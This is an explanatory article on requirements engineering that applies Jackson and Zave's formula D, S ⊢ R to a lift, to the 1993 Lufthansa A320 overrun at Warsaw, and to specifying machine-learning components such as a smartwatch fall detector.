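# Environmental assumptions in machine learning: requirements, specifications and the world they depend on

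## What are requirements, domain assumptions and specifications, and how can correct software still fail?

An environmental assumption is a statement about the world that the builders of a computer system take to be true and that must be true for the system to do its job. For example, the builders of a lift controller assume that the brake stops the car within a known distance, and the builders of a smartwatch that detects falls assume that the phone network will carry the call for help. If such an assumption is false, the system can fail, sometimes fatally, even though its software does exactly what the programmers intended. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system is for and what it needs from its surroundings, has had precise terms for this kind of failure since the 1990s.

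Machine learning systems, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to examples instead of from hand-written rules, depend on the same kind of assumptions. They also acquire new ones from the examples. For instance, a fall detector fitted to recorded falls works only to the extent that its wearers fall the way the people in the recordings did. But the vocabulary was developed for machines whose rules were all written by engineers, and it is easiest to learn from those machines.

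### The machine and its environment

Most of the vocabulary comes from Michael Jackson, a British software engineer, and Pamela Zave, a computer scientist who worked on it with him through the 1990s. Jackson (1995) drew the main division in the conference paper *The World and the Machine*, and Jackson (1997) explained it in detail in *The meaning of requirements*. The two also published *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* in 1997. Zave later summarized its lesson by writing that, for requirements, "the environment is not the most important thing--it is the only thing".

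The machine is the computer system to be built, which in practice is an ordinary computer plus the software that turns it into a lift controller or a booking system. The environment is the part of the world that the machine affects and that affects it, and where people will judge whether the machine was worth having. For a lift controller, Jackson includes in the environment the floors, the shaft, the motor and winding gear, the doors, the car, the buttons and lights, and the passengers. For an aircraft's electronics, he includes the pilot, the airframe, the surrounding air, the landing gear and the runway. The boundary between machine and environment depends on what is being built. For developers of an operating system kernel, the environment includes the other programs on the same computer.

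The machine and its environment interact only through what Jackson calls shared phenomena, which are events and states that belong to both. The machine controls some of these, such as turning on the lift motor, which is a single event even though the program and the switch maker's handbook give it different names. The environment controls others. When the car nears the second floor, a sensor in the shaft comes on and a bit in the computer's memory changes with it. All other phenomena are private to the machine or to the environment, so the machine can't detect, for example, that a passenger has given up waiting and taken the stairs.

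A requirement (R) is a condition in the environment that people want the machine to bring about. It usually concerns things some way off from the computer. The owner of a building wants the elevator to come to the floor where somebody pressed the button, and doesn't care about motor polarity. *Engineering and software engineering* gives the example of a radiotherapy system, whose success depends on whether patients get the prescribed dose at the prescribed place, which nobody can determine by reading the code.

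So there is a gap between what the machine can touch and what people want from it. Facts about the environment bridge it: cables, gravity and a brake connect the motor switch to the position of the car. A domain assumption, D for short, states such a fact, and states it as true whatever the machine does. (Jackson's own letter is E, for environment assertion.)

Jackson borrows two terms from grammar to distinguish D from R. In the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, which condenses Zave and Jackson's definitions, an indicative statement describes the environment as it would be without the machine or in spite of it, and an optative statement describes the environment as people would like it to be because of the machine. The same sentence can be either, which causes problems. A University of Washington lecture slide, *Optative vs. indicative moods*, repeats Jackson's example that everybody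 on the escalator is wearing shoes. Designers may rely on this if it is a fact, but if it is a wish, somebody has to enforce it and decide what happens when a barefoot passenger steps on.

Some domain assumptions deserve more trust than others. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde uses an automatic handbrake for cars as his running example and classifies statements about its world by what supports them. Natural laws always hold. Hypotheses, such as that nobody uses a handbrake below −50°, can turn out to be false. Expectations are assumptions about what people will do, for example that the driver will press the accelerator when she wants to set off. No controller can make her do that, so if the system depends on it, somebody has to write a procedure and see that people follow it.

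### D, S ⊢ R, worked on a lift

The remaining piece is the specification, S, which lays down how the machine must behave and mentions only shared phenomena. The three fit together in a single line:

D, S ⊢ R

The formula means that the requirement follows from the domain assumptions and the specification together. Showing that it does is called the satisfaction argument. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach the formula to students as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula. The notation varies, and *Gathering Requirements*, a textbook chapter for people who build products with machine learning, writes it as ASM ∧ SPEC ⊨ REQ.

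Jackson supplies the numbers for a lift. Take as R that when somebody calls the lift from a floor above the car, the car rises to that floor and stops level with it, to within half an inch. (The half inch is an addition, so that the arithmetic has a target.) D consists of four facts about the equipment:

- With the motor on and its polarity set upwards, the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds.
- The car can move only vertically, from one floor to the next.
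- The up-sensor at a floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inch above it.
- If the motor goes off while the car is rising, the car travels a further 8 inches and halts.

Under the specification S, the software responds to a call from above by setting the polarity upwards and turning the motor on. It turns the motor off when the up-sensor at the calling floor comes on.

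When a call arrives, the machine starts the motor and the car rises (first fact). The car must then pass the point 8.25 inches below the floor (second fact), where the sensor comes on (third fact) and the machine cuts the motor. The car rises 8 more inches (fourth fact) and halts a quarter of an inch below the floor (−8.25 + 8 = −0.25), so R holds.

If the brake wears until the car needs 12 inches to stop, the car halts at −8.25 + 12 = +3.75, nearly four inches above the floor, and somebody trips getting out. The controller received the same sensor signal as before and cut the motor at the same instant. Engineers who test the software against S will find no fault, because the software has none. The car misses the floor because brake wear has made one of the four facts false.

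The sum also leaves out the computer's reaction time. If the computer takes time t to react and the car is moving at speed v, the car stops at −0.25 + vt. At 40 inches per second, a delay of 10 milliseconds adds 0.4 inch and the car still stops within the half inch, but a delay of 20 milliseconds adds 0.8 inch and the car stops outside it. S therefore needs a time limit, such as "turn the motor off within 10 milliseconds".

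Jackson uses the symbol ⊢ to mean entailment, not implication. The implication D ∧ S ⇒ R would be a claim about the world, and such a claim can just happen to be true. Suppose somebody leaves the fourth fact, about the brake, out of D. In a building with a good brake, the car still stops level whenever the other three facts hold and the machine follows S, so the implication is true. But nobody could derive R from the written D and S, because the fact about the brake is missing. Entailment requires R to follow logically from D and S, with no other knowledge of the environment. A satisfaction argument that meets this requirement includes every fact about the world that it depends on, so a lift inspector who reads it learns that the brake needs checking.

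S is restricted in a similar way, because a programmer must be able to build the machine from S alone, without knowing anything about lifts. S can include "When the up-sensor comes on, turn the motor off within 10 milliseconds". It cannot include "Stop the car at the floor", because the programmer would have to find out how far a car coasts. Jackson makes this exact by requiring that S reduce to statements of two forms: whenever condition c holds, cause event e within time t; and whenever c holds, do not permit e. The machine must be able to work out whether c holds from the history of shared phenomena, and it must control e. The programmer can determine whether the computer can meet the limit t, because that depends only on the computer.

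The restriction makes a division of labour possible. People who understand lifts are responsible for D and R, people who understand computers are responsible for building a machine that satisfies S, and neither group has to master the other's subject. The restriction also exposes requirements that no software can meet. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Ordinary lift buttons don't identify who pressed them, so the machine has no condition c to act on. Someone would first have to change the equipment, which Jackson calls environment engineering and places outside software development.

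The domain assumptions D have to describe the environment with the machine installed and running, since a new system nearly always changes its surroundings.

### Where the argument can break

A satisfaction argument has few parts, so it can go wrong in only a few places. *Gathering Requirements* lists five, using the fall-detecting smartwatch as an example.

- R is wrong. The designers have responders sent to the wearer's home, and the wearer falls in the street.
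- D is false, or incomplete, or was true once. The designers count on satellite positioning to work indoors, or on users to type in their emergency contact correctly.
- S is wrong. It omits the rule that pressing "I'm fine" cancels the call.
- The parts do not fit together. Everybody accepts that a call sometimes fails to connect, S contains no second attempt, and R promises help regardless.
- The program departs from S. It waits 120 seconds where S has 30.

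The chapter argues that engineers spend most of their effort on implementation errors, for which they have plenty of testing tools, while wrong assumptions do more harm. It gives no figures to support this. Jackson makes the same distinction between two kinds of accident. The first kind involves programming errors, as in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine. In the second, the software meets its specification but disaster still follows, which he attributes to errors in the requirements or faulty reasoning about the environment.

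Which item on the list is at fault can depend on how the requirement is worded. In van Lamsweerde's handbrake example, the requirement is that the brake be off when the motor speeds up. He also notes that a car's motor speeds up when the air conditioner starts, so a car parked on a hill releases its brake on a hot day. One could say that the requirement, R, was wrong, because the driver wanted the brake to release when she set off. Or one could take what she wanted as R and say that the domain assumption, D, was false, because it treated a rising motor speed as a sign that she was setting off.

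The formula in the fourth item can hold for the wrong reason, because in ordinary logic contradictory premises entail everything. If D contains two statements that cannot both be true, D, S ⊢ R holds for any R. Whoever writes the argument therefore also has to show that D and S can be true together.

A domain assumption can only be true or false once its words have a settled meaning. Jackson therefore wants each basic term to have a designation, an informal rule by which people can recognise the thing in the world. His example of what can go wrong without one is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a light on the control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The light depended on the current in the electromagnet that worked the valve, and nobody had written down whether "shut" referred to the current or to the valve.

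### Lufthansa 2904

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320, flight 2904 from Frankfurt, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died, a pilot and a passenger. Writers on software have since used the accident as the standard example of a false domain assumption.

*Gathering Requirements* uses the example of thrust reversers, which turn engine exhaust forwards to slow an aircraft down. Opening them in flight would be extremely dangerous, so R is that they must not engage in the air. The software has no input that directly indicates whether the aircraft is in the air, so the designers used two measurements. The aircraft counts as landed if at least 6.3 tonnes rest on each main landing gear, or if the wheels turn faster than 72 knots. At Warsaw neither condition held for several seconds after touchdown, because the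 wheels slid on the water without spinning up and the wind kept the weight off one landing gear. The software therefore kept the reversers locked, as S required. *The A320 Accident in Warsaw*, an overview that collects the technical analyses, reports that the reversers and wing spoilers came into action 9 seconds after touchdown, and the wheel brakes after 13 seconds.

The outline is correct, but some of the details are wrong, and correcting them changes which assumption one would call false. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's official *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives flight recorder data for every second of the landing. The right main wheels touched down at 15:33:48, 770 metres past the start of a 2,800-metre runway. The nose wheel followed three seconds later, and a second after that the pilots had the reverser levers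 at full. The left main wheels touched down at 15:33:57, 1,525 metres from the start of the runway. Two seconds later the spoilers were fully open, and by 15:34:02 the reversers had reached full effect. The aircraft crossed the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit the embankment 90 metres beyond.

Three devices were supposed to stop the aircraft, each with its own rule: the reversers, the wheel brakes and the ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that rise after landing to destroy lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Two other papers examine the rules closely, and the accounts do not agree. *Analysis of a Technical Description of the Airbus A320 Braking System* (Ladkin, 1995) reads the crew's operating manual as a specification. *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (Leyman, 1996) models the physics; Leyman had been responsible for the A320's landing gear at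 British Aerospace.

| Account | Ground spoilers | Thrust reversers | Wheel brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Commission | Both main struts compressed, or both main wheels above 72 knots | Both main struts compressed | Both main wheels above 80% of a computed reference speed |
| Ladkin, quoting the crew manual | Main gear touchdown, or more than 72 knots during the take-off run | A "main gear compressed" signal | Anti-skid releases a brake when its wheel turns slower than 87% of a reference speed |
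| Leyman | Both main wheels on the ground, or one on the ground and wheel speed above 72 knots | The same as for the spoilers | Main wheels above 80% of a computed reference speed |
| *Gathering Requirements* | – | 6.3 tonnes on each main gear, or wheels above 72 knots | – |

The commission's technical description is preferable, although its narrative mistakenly gives 72 knots for the brakes in two places. According to that description, the textbook wrongly applies the spoilers' rule to the reversers. The reversers had no second way of detecting a landing, so even on a dry runway with the wheels spinning freely, they would have stayed locked until the left strut compressed. The crew could not override the lock on the spoilers or the reversers.

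According to the manual Ladkin quotes, the spoilers extend at "touch down" of the main gear, which is an event in the world. The system actually responded to two switches and two wheel speeds, so the description pilots learned from relied on an unstated domain assumption that those signals would indicate touchdown. Ladkin also complains that the manual uses "speed" in several places without defining which measured speed. He wants pilots to have an exact specification. At Warsaw, the crew felt the right wheels touch, took this for a complete landing, and pressed brakes that did not respond.

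Nothing at Warsaw violated the textbook's requirement, since the reversers never opened in the air, but that requirement is incomplete. A fuller R is that the reversers stay shut in the air and open on the ground when the pilot asks. S was that they open if the pilot asks and both struts are compressed. For the first half of R to follow from S, compressed struts must mean that the aircraft is on the ground, which was true throughout at Warsaw. The second half needs the converse, that an aircraft on the ground has both struts compressed, which was false for nine seconds.

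Even whether D was false depends on what "on the ground" designates. For most of those nine seconds, the A320 was rolling on its right wheels and nose wheel, with the left wheels clear of the runway. If "on the ground" means that all the wheels carry weight, the sensors were correct and D was true. The fault then lies in R, which didn't require braking in a state where the passengers badly needed it. If "on the ground" means rolling along the runway, D was false. People who call Warsaw a case of a false domain assumption are using the second meaning, which is reasonable, but they don't say so.

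Wind only partly explains why the struts stayed extended. The pilots had deliberately banked to the right against the crosswind, so one leg came down first. Speed mattered more, because the wings of an aircraft that lands too fast still carry much of its weight. Leyman estimates that at 152 knots, about the speed of first contact, the wings carried 51.5 tonnes and the runway only 7.3. Compressing one strut took 6.3 tonnes, so the weight on the runway was enough for one strut but far too little for both. Even with the wings perfectly level, the system would have waited about 4 seconds. The spoilers are meant to remove this lift, but the lift kept the struts from compressing enough to release them.

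The wheel-speed check, which was the other way to enable the spoilers, failed for a related reason. Lightly loaded, worn tyres on standing water aquaplane, riding on a film of water without spinning. *Gathering Requirements* credits the designers with some redundancy for using two measurements. The two were not independent, though, because a fast landing on a wet runway made both fail.

### What the retellings leave out

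The Main Commission named as the cause of the accident the flight crew's wrong decisions and actions after they heard of windshear, a sudden change of wind, on the approach. It then listed the design of the braking logic and the limited information in the manual about landing distances as factors that also affected the crew's actions. This finding may surprise readers who know the accident only from software textbooks.

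The commission had grounds for that order. The tower had reported a light wind from ahead and to the right, based on outdated data. A front was passing over the airfield, and at touchdown the aircraft had a tailwind of 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The cockpit display showed the tailwind, but the crew did not act on it. They had added speed as a precaution against windshear and crossed the 50-foot point at 159 knots, against a reference speed of about 130. Three or four millimetres of rain had fallen on the runway, and three of the four main tyres had lost much of their tread. The pilots could have broken off the landing and gone around. The embankment stood on the runway's centreline and was missing from the published description of the airport.

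Leyman estimated how much each factor contributed. Some of the aerodynamic values in his model are his own estimates, but the model puts the point where the aircraft slowed to 70 knots within two metres of where it happened. In the model, the aircraft needs about 3,160 metres to stop under that day's conditions, with 2,830 available. Removing only the delay in braking reduces the distance to 2,745 metres, and removing only the excess airspeed reduces it to 2,700, so either change keeps the aircraft on the runway. Holding only the tailwind to its limit gives 2,955 metres, which is still too far. He concludes that the crew's decisions, the design and the conditions at the airfield were all causes, and that trying to pick out one is not useful.

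That seems right, and the software writers' use of the case still holds in a weaker form. The lock-out was one of several things that might have saved the aircraft had they been different. But the excess speed and the braking logic are more closely connected than they appear in the table of distances. Leyman reckoned that the logic worked for landings up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual let pilots add up to 15 knots for windshear, which left a margin of 8. Lufthansa's let them add 20, which left 3, and the wind that day was gusting. The braking logic relied on what van Lamsweerde calls an expectation, in this case that pilots would land below a certain speed. The machine could not enforce this, and Lufthansa's instructions allowed pilots to use up most of the margin.

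### Three repairs

When D turns out to be false, there are three things to change: R, S or the world.

Weakening R means promising less. The owner of the lift with the worn brake could promise only that the car stops within four inches of the floor. That may be acceptable for carrying crates, but not for a passenger in a wheelchair.

Strengthening S means requiring more of the machine, so that the argument no longer needs the false assumption. The lift needs no new equipment for this. The sensor's range ends a quarter of an inch above the floor, so the sensor switches off again if the car stops 3.75 inches too high. S could require the machine to detect this, keep the doors shut and raise an alarm. The new argument still relies on assumptions, such as that the sensor has not failed. *Gathering Requirements* recommends the same kind of repair for the smartwatch, which is to add a sensor that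 detects whether the watch is on its owner's wrist. The designers then no longer have to assume that every movement of the watch is a movement of the wearer.

The last repair is to make D true. The owner replaces the brake and pays somebody to measure the stopping distance every month. Programmers tend to overlook this option because it involves no programming. Jackson calls it engineering "of the world", as distinct from engineering in it, in the 1995 paper that *Gathering Requirements* quotes.

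After the Warsaw accident, people proposed or tried all three. The Main Commission asked for corrections to the landing distances in Lufthansa's manual, so that pilots who come in fast would know to expect a longer roll. This is a weaker but accurate promise. The Commission also asked Airbus to look into letting crews operate spoilers and reversers in an emergency regardless of the sensor readings. Such a change to S would have helped at Warsaw, but the protection against opening a reverser in flight would then depend partly on an assumption about how pilots act under stress.

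Leyman heard informally of two further changes. For a time, Lufthansa advised its pilots to use less than full flap in extreme weather. This reduces the wings' lift after touchdown and so changes the world in which the logic operates. Airbus later introduced logic that sheds part of the lift as soon as the aircraft touches down, while keeping enough for the pilots to take off again if necessary. It is hard to say which kind of repair this is, because Airbus changed S, but the new S also presses the aircraft onto its wheels, so the old assumption about compressed struts comes true sooner.

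## What takes the place of the specification when behaviour is learned from data?

Engineers wrote every rule in S for the lift and the A320, so anyone could compare the rules with D and R to look for gaps. Developers fit a learned component to data instead of writing its rules. Software engineers disagree about what then takes the place of S. Some say it is the data, and others say it is the trained model, the scores the model has to reach, or whatever parts of a specification people can still write down.

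### The fall detector, written out

The smartwatch in *Gathering Requirements*, a chapter of Christian Kästner's textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025), is a good example to test these proposals on. The watch is for elderly people. Its accelerometer and gyroscope measure acceleration and rotation, and it contacts the emergency services through the wearer's phone.

R is that emergency responders get a call when the wearer has fallen. D includes these assumptions:

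- The sensor readings correctly represent the movement of the watch.
- The wearer puts the watch on correctly and keeps it charged.
- The watch and the phone have a stable Bluetooth connection.
- The responders act on a call.

S has two parts because the software has two components. One is a controller that programmers write by hand. Its specification is to issue the call 30 seconds after receiving the signal "fall detected", unless the wearer has pressed "I'm fine". The other is a model fitted to recordings of movement. Its specification is to output "fall detected" if the readings are similar to the developers' training data.

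The controller's part is a specification (S) in Jackson's sense, because the computer can detect the signal and the button press and controls the outgoing call. A tester could use a stopwatch to check whether the controller meets it.

The model's part is not, because S does not define "similar". Swatting a fly resembles a fall in some ways and not in others, and S leaves open which ways count. The programmer can't replace the line with "output 'fall detected' when the wearer falls", because the fall itself is private to the environment and the machine has only the readings. Taken literally, "behave as the examples do" covers only the developers' existing recordings. A lookup table that stored each recording with its label would comply, but it would miss every new fall.

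Kästner makes the same point with two function descriptions. One function computes tax deductions, and its description refers the programmer to a section of the tax code. The other transcribes speech, and its description is "return the text spoken within the audio file". He argues that developers turn to machine learning precisely when they have no rule to write down. He also concedes that complete, formal specifications are rare in ordinary software and that engineers routinely manage with vague ones. That is a fair reason not to overstate the difference. Still, somebody who doubts the tax function can read the law and work out the right deduction from the same inputs, whereas no comparable text explains how to get from accelerometer readings to the word "fall".

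Suppose a wearer slides slowly out of an armchair and cannot get up, and the watch does not call for help. The sensors, battery and phone all work, but the developers trained the model on recordings of people who fell abruptly from a standing position. If a bug is a mismatch between a program and its specification S, whether this watch has a bug depends on what S is.

### The data as the specification

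Developers usually collect one set of examples, fit the model to most of them and hold back the rest as test data. In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019) instead propose treating the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as the design specification. Somebody first decides what conditions the system will encounter and collects test data to match. The developers may then choose any training data they like, as long as the model does well on the test data.

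The worked example is a detector that distinguishes pedestrians from vehicles. An environment specification sets the mix of test images at 40% from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights. A performance specification requires the detector to recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles by day, and 85% of both at night.

Separate targets prevent a good average from hiding poor detection at night. If pedestrians are equally common in all four conditions, the pedestrian targets average 88% (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 85). A detector that recognises 95% of pedestrians by day but only 77.5% at night has the same average.

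The two tables have different roles in the satisfaction argument. The mix of weather and light is a claim about where and when people will drive, so it belongs in D and could be false, while the targets are demands on the machine.

Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, are more cautious, writing that the data "could be considered as detailed requirements" for a learned component. They divide the component's requirements into data requirements, which engineers derive from the needs of the surrounding system and its operating conditions, and model requirements, such as performance targets with tolerances and limits on the outputs. One or both must cover everything the system needs from the component. They also suggest that the model's structure and parameters could count as detailed requirements.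 This is a very loose use of the term, since the parameters are a result of training.

Using the training data as the specification is attractive because the data are the most detailed account anybody has of what the model should do, but they are a finite list of cases that doesn't include the conditions under which it applies. Kuwajima and colleagues describe these preconditions as implicitly encoded in the training data. To find out how this affects quality control, they took 366 quantities that engineers count under an international standard for software quality and checked each against four weaknesses of learned models. Only 20 of the 1,464 combinations caused a problem, but those 20 affect both of the quantities that the standard uses to measure functional correctness: the number of functions and the number that are incorrect. "Detects pedestrians" could be one function or hundreds,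 since pedestrians may be young or old and may carry bags or umbrellas, so nobody can say how many functions are incorrect.

In their scheme, the developer specifies the test data at the start and the client has to agree to them. In the armchair case, if the test data include slow slides and the model misses its target for them, the model has a bug and the developer is responsible. If the test data include no slow slides, the model has no bug, and the developer and client share responsibility for a poor specification. A recording with the wrong label is a bug in the specification, and whoever labelled or approved it is responsible.

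Without separately agreed test data, the ruling is much less clear, because the same recordings then both define what the developer should build and supply the material for building it, and nobody outside the project has agreed to them. Agreeing on data is also hard. Heyn, Mao and colleagues, in *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, still describe specifying data requirements as a challenge for requirements engineering.

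### The trained model as the specification

Kästner looks for S one step later, in the trained model. His argument depends on the distinction between verification, which checks a program against its specification, and validation, which checks whether the program or the specification meets the customer's needs. His example is a function that takes a date and returns the next day's date in the Gregorian calendar. Tests can verify the function, but if the customer wanted the Hebrew calendar, it still passes every test and only validation reveals the mistake.

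He argues that checking a learned model is validation, because there is no prior specification S to verify it against. One can, however, regard the model itself as a specification that the training procedure has derived from data. Implementing it is then easy, since tools generate most of the code. On this view, training is more like requirements engineering than programming. The training procedure generalizes from many examples, much as a requirements engineer listens to many people and generalizes from what they want to a set of rules. Asking whether the data are representative is like asking whether the engineer interviewed everyone concerned.

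Unlike the word "similar", the trained model gives a definite output for every possible reading. It also refers only to readings and outputs, so it meets Jackson's restriction on S. But people can't use it as they use other specifications. A reader could use the lift's S to work out where the car would stop, whereas Kästner acknowledges that people can seldom interpret a learned model well enough to judge whether it fits the problem. Verification also becomes pointless, because a model always satisfies a specification that is the model itself.

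Retraining causes another difficulty. Kuwajima and colleagues cite the rule of thumb "change anything, change everything", which means that retraining after even a small change alters the whole model. If the model is S, every update replaces S. New recordings of bicycle accidents might change how the watch responds to gardening, so somebody would have to validate the whole watch again.

On this account, the watch that stayed silent beside the armchair has no bug, because S for those readings was "no fall" and the watch did as S required. The failure was in validation, and the person responsible is whoever accepted the model as suitable for elderly people without finding out how they fall. Ordinary bugs can still occur in the code around the model. *Gathering Requirements* gives the example of a controller that crashes when an unusually hard fall produces a reading above a certain value.

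Kästner accepts this consequence and advises against the term "model bug". He thinks people should ask whether a model fits its purpose, since everybody expects some wrong outputs and a single one is no reason to reject the model. He compares models to Newton's laws, which are inaccurate near the speed of light but still useful at everyday speeds.

He seems right that the checking is validation. But if a model can't have bugs, it is hard to say when a developer has failed to deliver. A client paying for a fall detector needs agreed grounds for rejecting it.

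### Thresholds and the context of use

Berry argues in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence* that the specification of a learned component consists of the measures people use to evaluate it, the values they will accept, the facts about its use that justify those values, and any training data the component needs.

His example has two programs that do the same task, which is to pick out the images that contain a stop sign. The first collects images for training the second, and the second runs in a self-driving car. Suppose that the first program receives 1,000 images, of which 200 contain a stop sign. It returns 400, and 190 of those really do contain one. Berry calculates three measures:

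- Recall, the share of the stop-sign images that the program found, is 190/200 = 95%.
- Precision, the share of the returned images that contain a stop sign, is 190/400 = 47.5%.
- The share of the images that the program removed is 1 − 400/1,000 = 60%.

These figures are good enough for collecting training images. People have to check the 400 returned images by hand and throw out the 210 without a stop sign, but otherwise they would have to check all 1,000. The program reduces the number of images they look at for each sign they find from five to about two. The only effect of the low precision is some extra checking time, because every image left in the checked collection has a stop sign.

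In the car, the same figures would be dangerous because nobody can check the program's output before the car has to brake. The program misses one stop-sign image in 20, and more than half of its alarms are false. If the car brakes for a false alarm, the driver behind may run into it. The program is identical in both cases, so Berry concludes that a specification cannot determine whether a program is acceptable unless it includes the context of use.

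He takes the acceptable values from human performance, measured as the average recall and precision of several people doing the task. For stop signs he guesses that both are about 99%, and he notes that somebody should test this. The driving program has to reach both values. The collecting program has to beat the human recall once people have checked its output, and the checking has to take less time than doing the whole task by hand.

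By that rule, a recall of 95% is too low if his guess of 99% is right, although he calls the figures "not bad". For a training set, the ten missing images probably don't matter, since another batch would make up the number. They would matter if all ten showed signs covered in snow, because the driving program would then learn from a collection with no snow-covered signs.

Berry also writes that the same algorithm and training data would give both programs the same recall and precision. This holds only if both receive the same mix of images. The collecting program returned 210 of the 800 images without a sign, or about 26%. If only 10 in every 1,000 images from a car's camera show a stop sign, a program with the same error rates would find 9.5 of the ten on average and return about 260 of the other 990. Its precision would fall to about 3.5%. The context therefore affects the measures as well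 as the values that people can accept.

A car also takes many successive images of each sign as it passes, so a recall of 95% per image does not imply the same recall per sign. Calculating the recall per sign requires knowing whether the misses are isolated or come in long runs.

The choice of measure needs the same care. Kästner gives the example of screening for a cancer that one patient in 2,000 has. A program that always answers "no cancer" is right more than 99.9% of the time but misses every case. Falls are rare too, so a watch that never called anyone would also have excellent accuracy despite missing every fall.

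Berry admits that his kind of specification leaves a good deal to judgement, such as what to do if one measure just misses its threshold and the others pass. He also describes his son's medical start-up, which had several models with high precision, none of which found more than half of the cases. The models tended to find different cases, so he recommended running all of them and pooling the results. The threshold then applies to the pooled results rather than to each model.

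Under Berry's proposal, the watch is defective if it misses more falls than the threshold allows. Missing one slide from an armchair is not a bug. The developer is responsible for a defect, and whoever set the threshold and described the context is responsible for whether they suit the wearers. If many wearers slide out of chairs but the testers measured recall only on abrupt falls, the description of the context was wrong, even though the developer may have met the threshold.

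A recall threshold limits how many falls the watch may miss, but not which ones. A recall of 95% could mean that the watch misses one in 20 of each wearer's falls, or every fall of one wearer in 20.

### The parts that people can still write

Some people therefore try to write down at least part of what the model must do. In a 2019 paper that Berry discusses, Rahimi and colleagues start from the concepts of the domain. For a concept that is hard to define, such as "pedestrian", they build a benchmark from material on the Web and use it to find gaps in the data and the model. A specification in their style requires the detector to recognise pedestrians on foot, on a scooter and in a wheelchair.

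Berry doubts that this is any easier to act on than a requirement to locate pedestrians to within half a metre. He has a point about the programmer, who still doesn't know what a wheelchair looks like in pixels. But the line is useful to a tester, who now knows which images to collect and can report that the detector fails on wheelchairs. A similar line for the watch would list falls from standing, out of bed and out of a chair. The silent watch would then have a bug, and the developer would be responsible for it unless the list had left out chairs, in which case the list's author would be.

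Human performance is another source of specifications, and Berry's thresholds already draw on it. He cites a 2020 paper by Hu and colleagues that proposes basing specifications for machine perception on human performance. This approach suits tasks such as spotting stop signs, which people do well from the same images as the machine. For the fall detector, the right comparison is less clear. Someone in the room would recognise nearly every fall, while someone with only the accelerometer readings might do worse than the watch.

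Logical constraints are the most exact of these partial specifications. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) defines unintended behaviour as the violation of a requirement, and argues that people often know the requirement before they collect any data. It uses 22 road videos, each about eight minutes long, in which every object carries some of 41 possible labels. The videos come with 243 constraints on which labels can go together. For instance, a traffic light cannot be both red and green, and it cannot move.

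Researchers had trained six modern video models on these recordings in the usual way. A model gives each label a score between 0 and 1 and outputs the labels whose score is above a threshold. Whatever the threshold, at least 89% of the predictions broke at least one constraint. One model labelled a traffic light red and, one frame later, labelled the same light both red and green.

These constraints fit Jackson's scheme well. "A traffic light is never red and green at once" belongs in D because it is a statement about the world. "Never output both labels for the same object" belongs in S because the machine controls its own output and can check it. Engineers can build this rule into the model so that the model cannot violate it. A statement in D can still be false, though. For example, the assumption that traffic lights do not move fails when a lorry carries them to a building site.

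The constraints also expose mistakes in the data. Some training labels described a vehicle as both incoming and outgoing, which the constraints rule out. If the data were the whole specification, a model that reproduced this mistake would be correct. Giunchiglia and colleagues find it odd to train a model on labels known to be wrong and then fix its outputs.

Their other example compares constraints directly with accuracy. The chance that a patient develops diabetes within ten years cannot be lower than the chance within five, so predicted risk must never fall as the period gets longer. Using records from UK Biobank, a large British health study, they trained a separate model for each period from one to ten years, with nothing to keep the ten models consistent. About 20% of patients received at least one prediction that broke the rule when the models used logistic regression or random forests,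 and over 99% did when they used XGBoost or neural networks. Random forests had the fewest violations but the worst score on a standard measure of performance at five years. Good scores therefore do not show that a model satisfies even an obvious constraint. Giunchiglia and colleagues add that the practical harm in this example is probably small.

A constraint is easy to satisfy with a useless model. One that gives every patient a 1% risk for one year, 2% for two years and so on up to 10% never breaks the rule. The same is true of what Kästner calls invariants, which relate the outputs for two different inputs. One of his examples is that cropping a scan slightly should not change a cancer prognosis:

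for all x, f(x) = f(crop(x))

Here x is a scan and f(x) is the model's output for it. Testers can check this without knowing whether the patient has cancer, which helps because the right answer is not readily available for most new inputs. Kästner's lecture slides *Model Quality 2* call this difficulty the oracle problem. But a model that always answers "no cancer" also passes this test.

Partial specifications therefore have to be combined with thresholds. A violated constraint is a bug even in a model with excellent recall, and the developer is responsible for it. If a constraint is missing, the responsibility lies with domain experts, who have no established procedure for finding all the constraints. The framework in *From Failure to Alignment A Requirements Engineering Framework for Machine Learning* (2026) starts from the observation that machine learning still lacks a systematic requirements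 process.

### When the specification can be false

Berry draws a further conclusion from including the data in S. The lift's S consisted of orders, such as when to turn the motor off, and all the claims about the world were in D. An order may be bad, and a controller may fail to carry it out, but an order is neither true nor false.

Suppose that S includes the recordings for the watch, and that one of them is labelled "fall". The label is a claim about what happened to a particular person, and it is false if she only sat down hard. Berry argues that once S contains data about the world, whether S is true becomes an empirical question. Somebody has to check it against what happened, because reading it carefully is not enough.

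He also writes that the truth of the whole formula D, S ⊢ R is empirical. For Jackson, though, whether R follows from D and S is a matter of logic, and only D has to be checked against the world. S now contains some claims of the kind that used to be only in D.

The line between S and D has therefore moved, and dividing the work between programmers and domain experts no longer works so well. The people who label the recordings have to know what a fall is, but their labels serve as instructions to the training procedure. Berry adds that D must now include the assumption that the data are true and representative of the world.

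A threshold can also be a requirement that looks like a specification. By Jackson's rule, "Find 95% of the images that contain a stop sign" is a requirement and does not belong in S, because the machine cannot determine for certain which images contain one. A stricter version would refer to a fixed list: of these 1,000 images, return at least 190 of the 200 labelled "stop sign". Anyone with the list can check that without knowing what a stop sign looks like. D then has to contain the claims that the labels are right and that the images encountered in use resemble those on the list.

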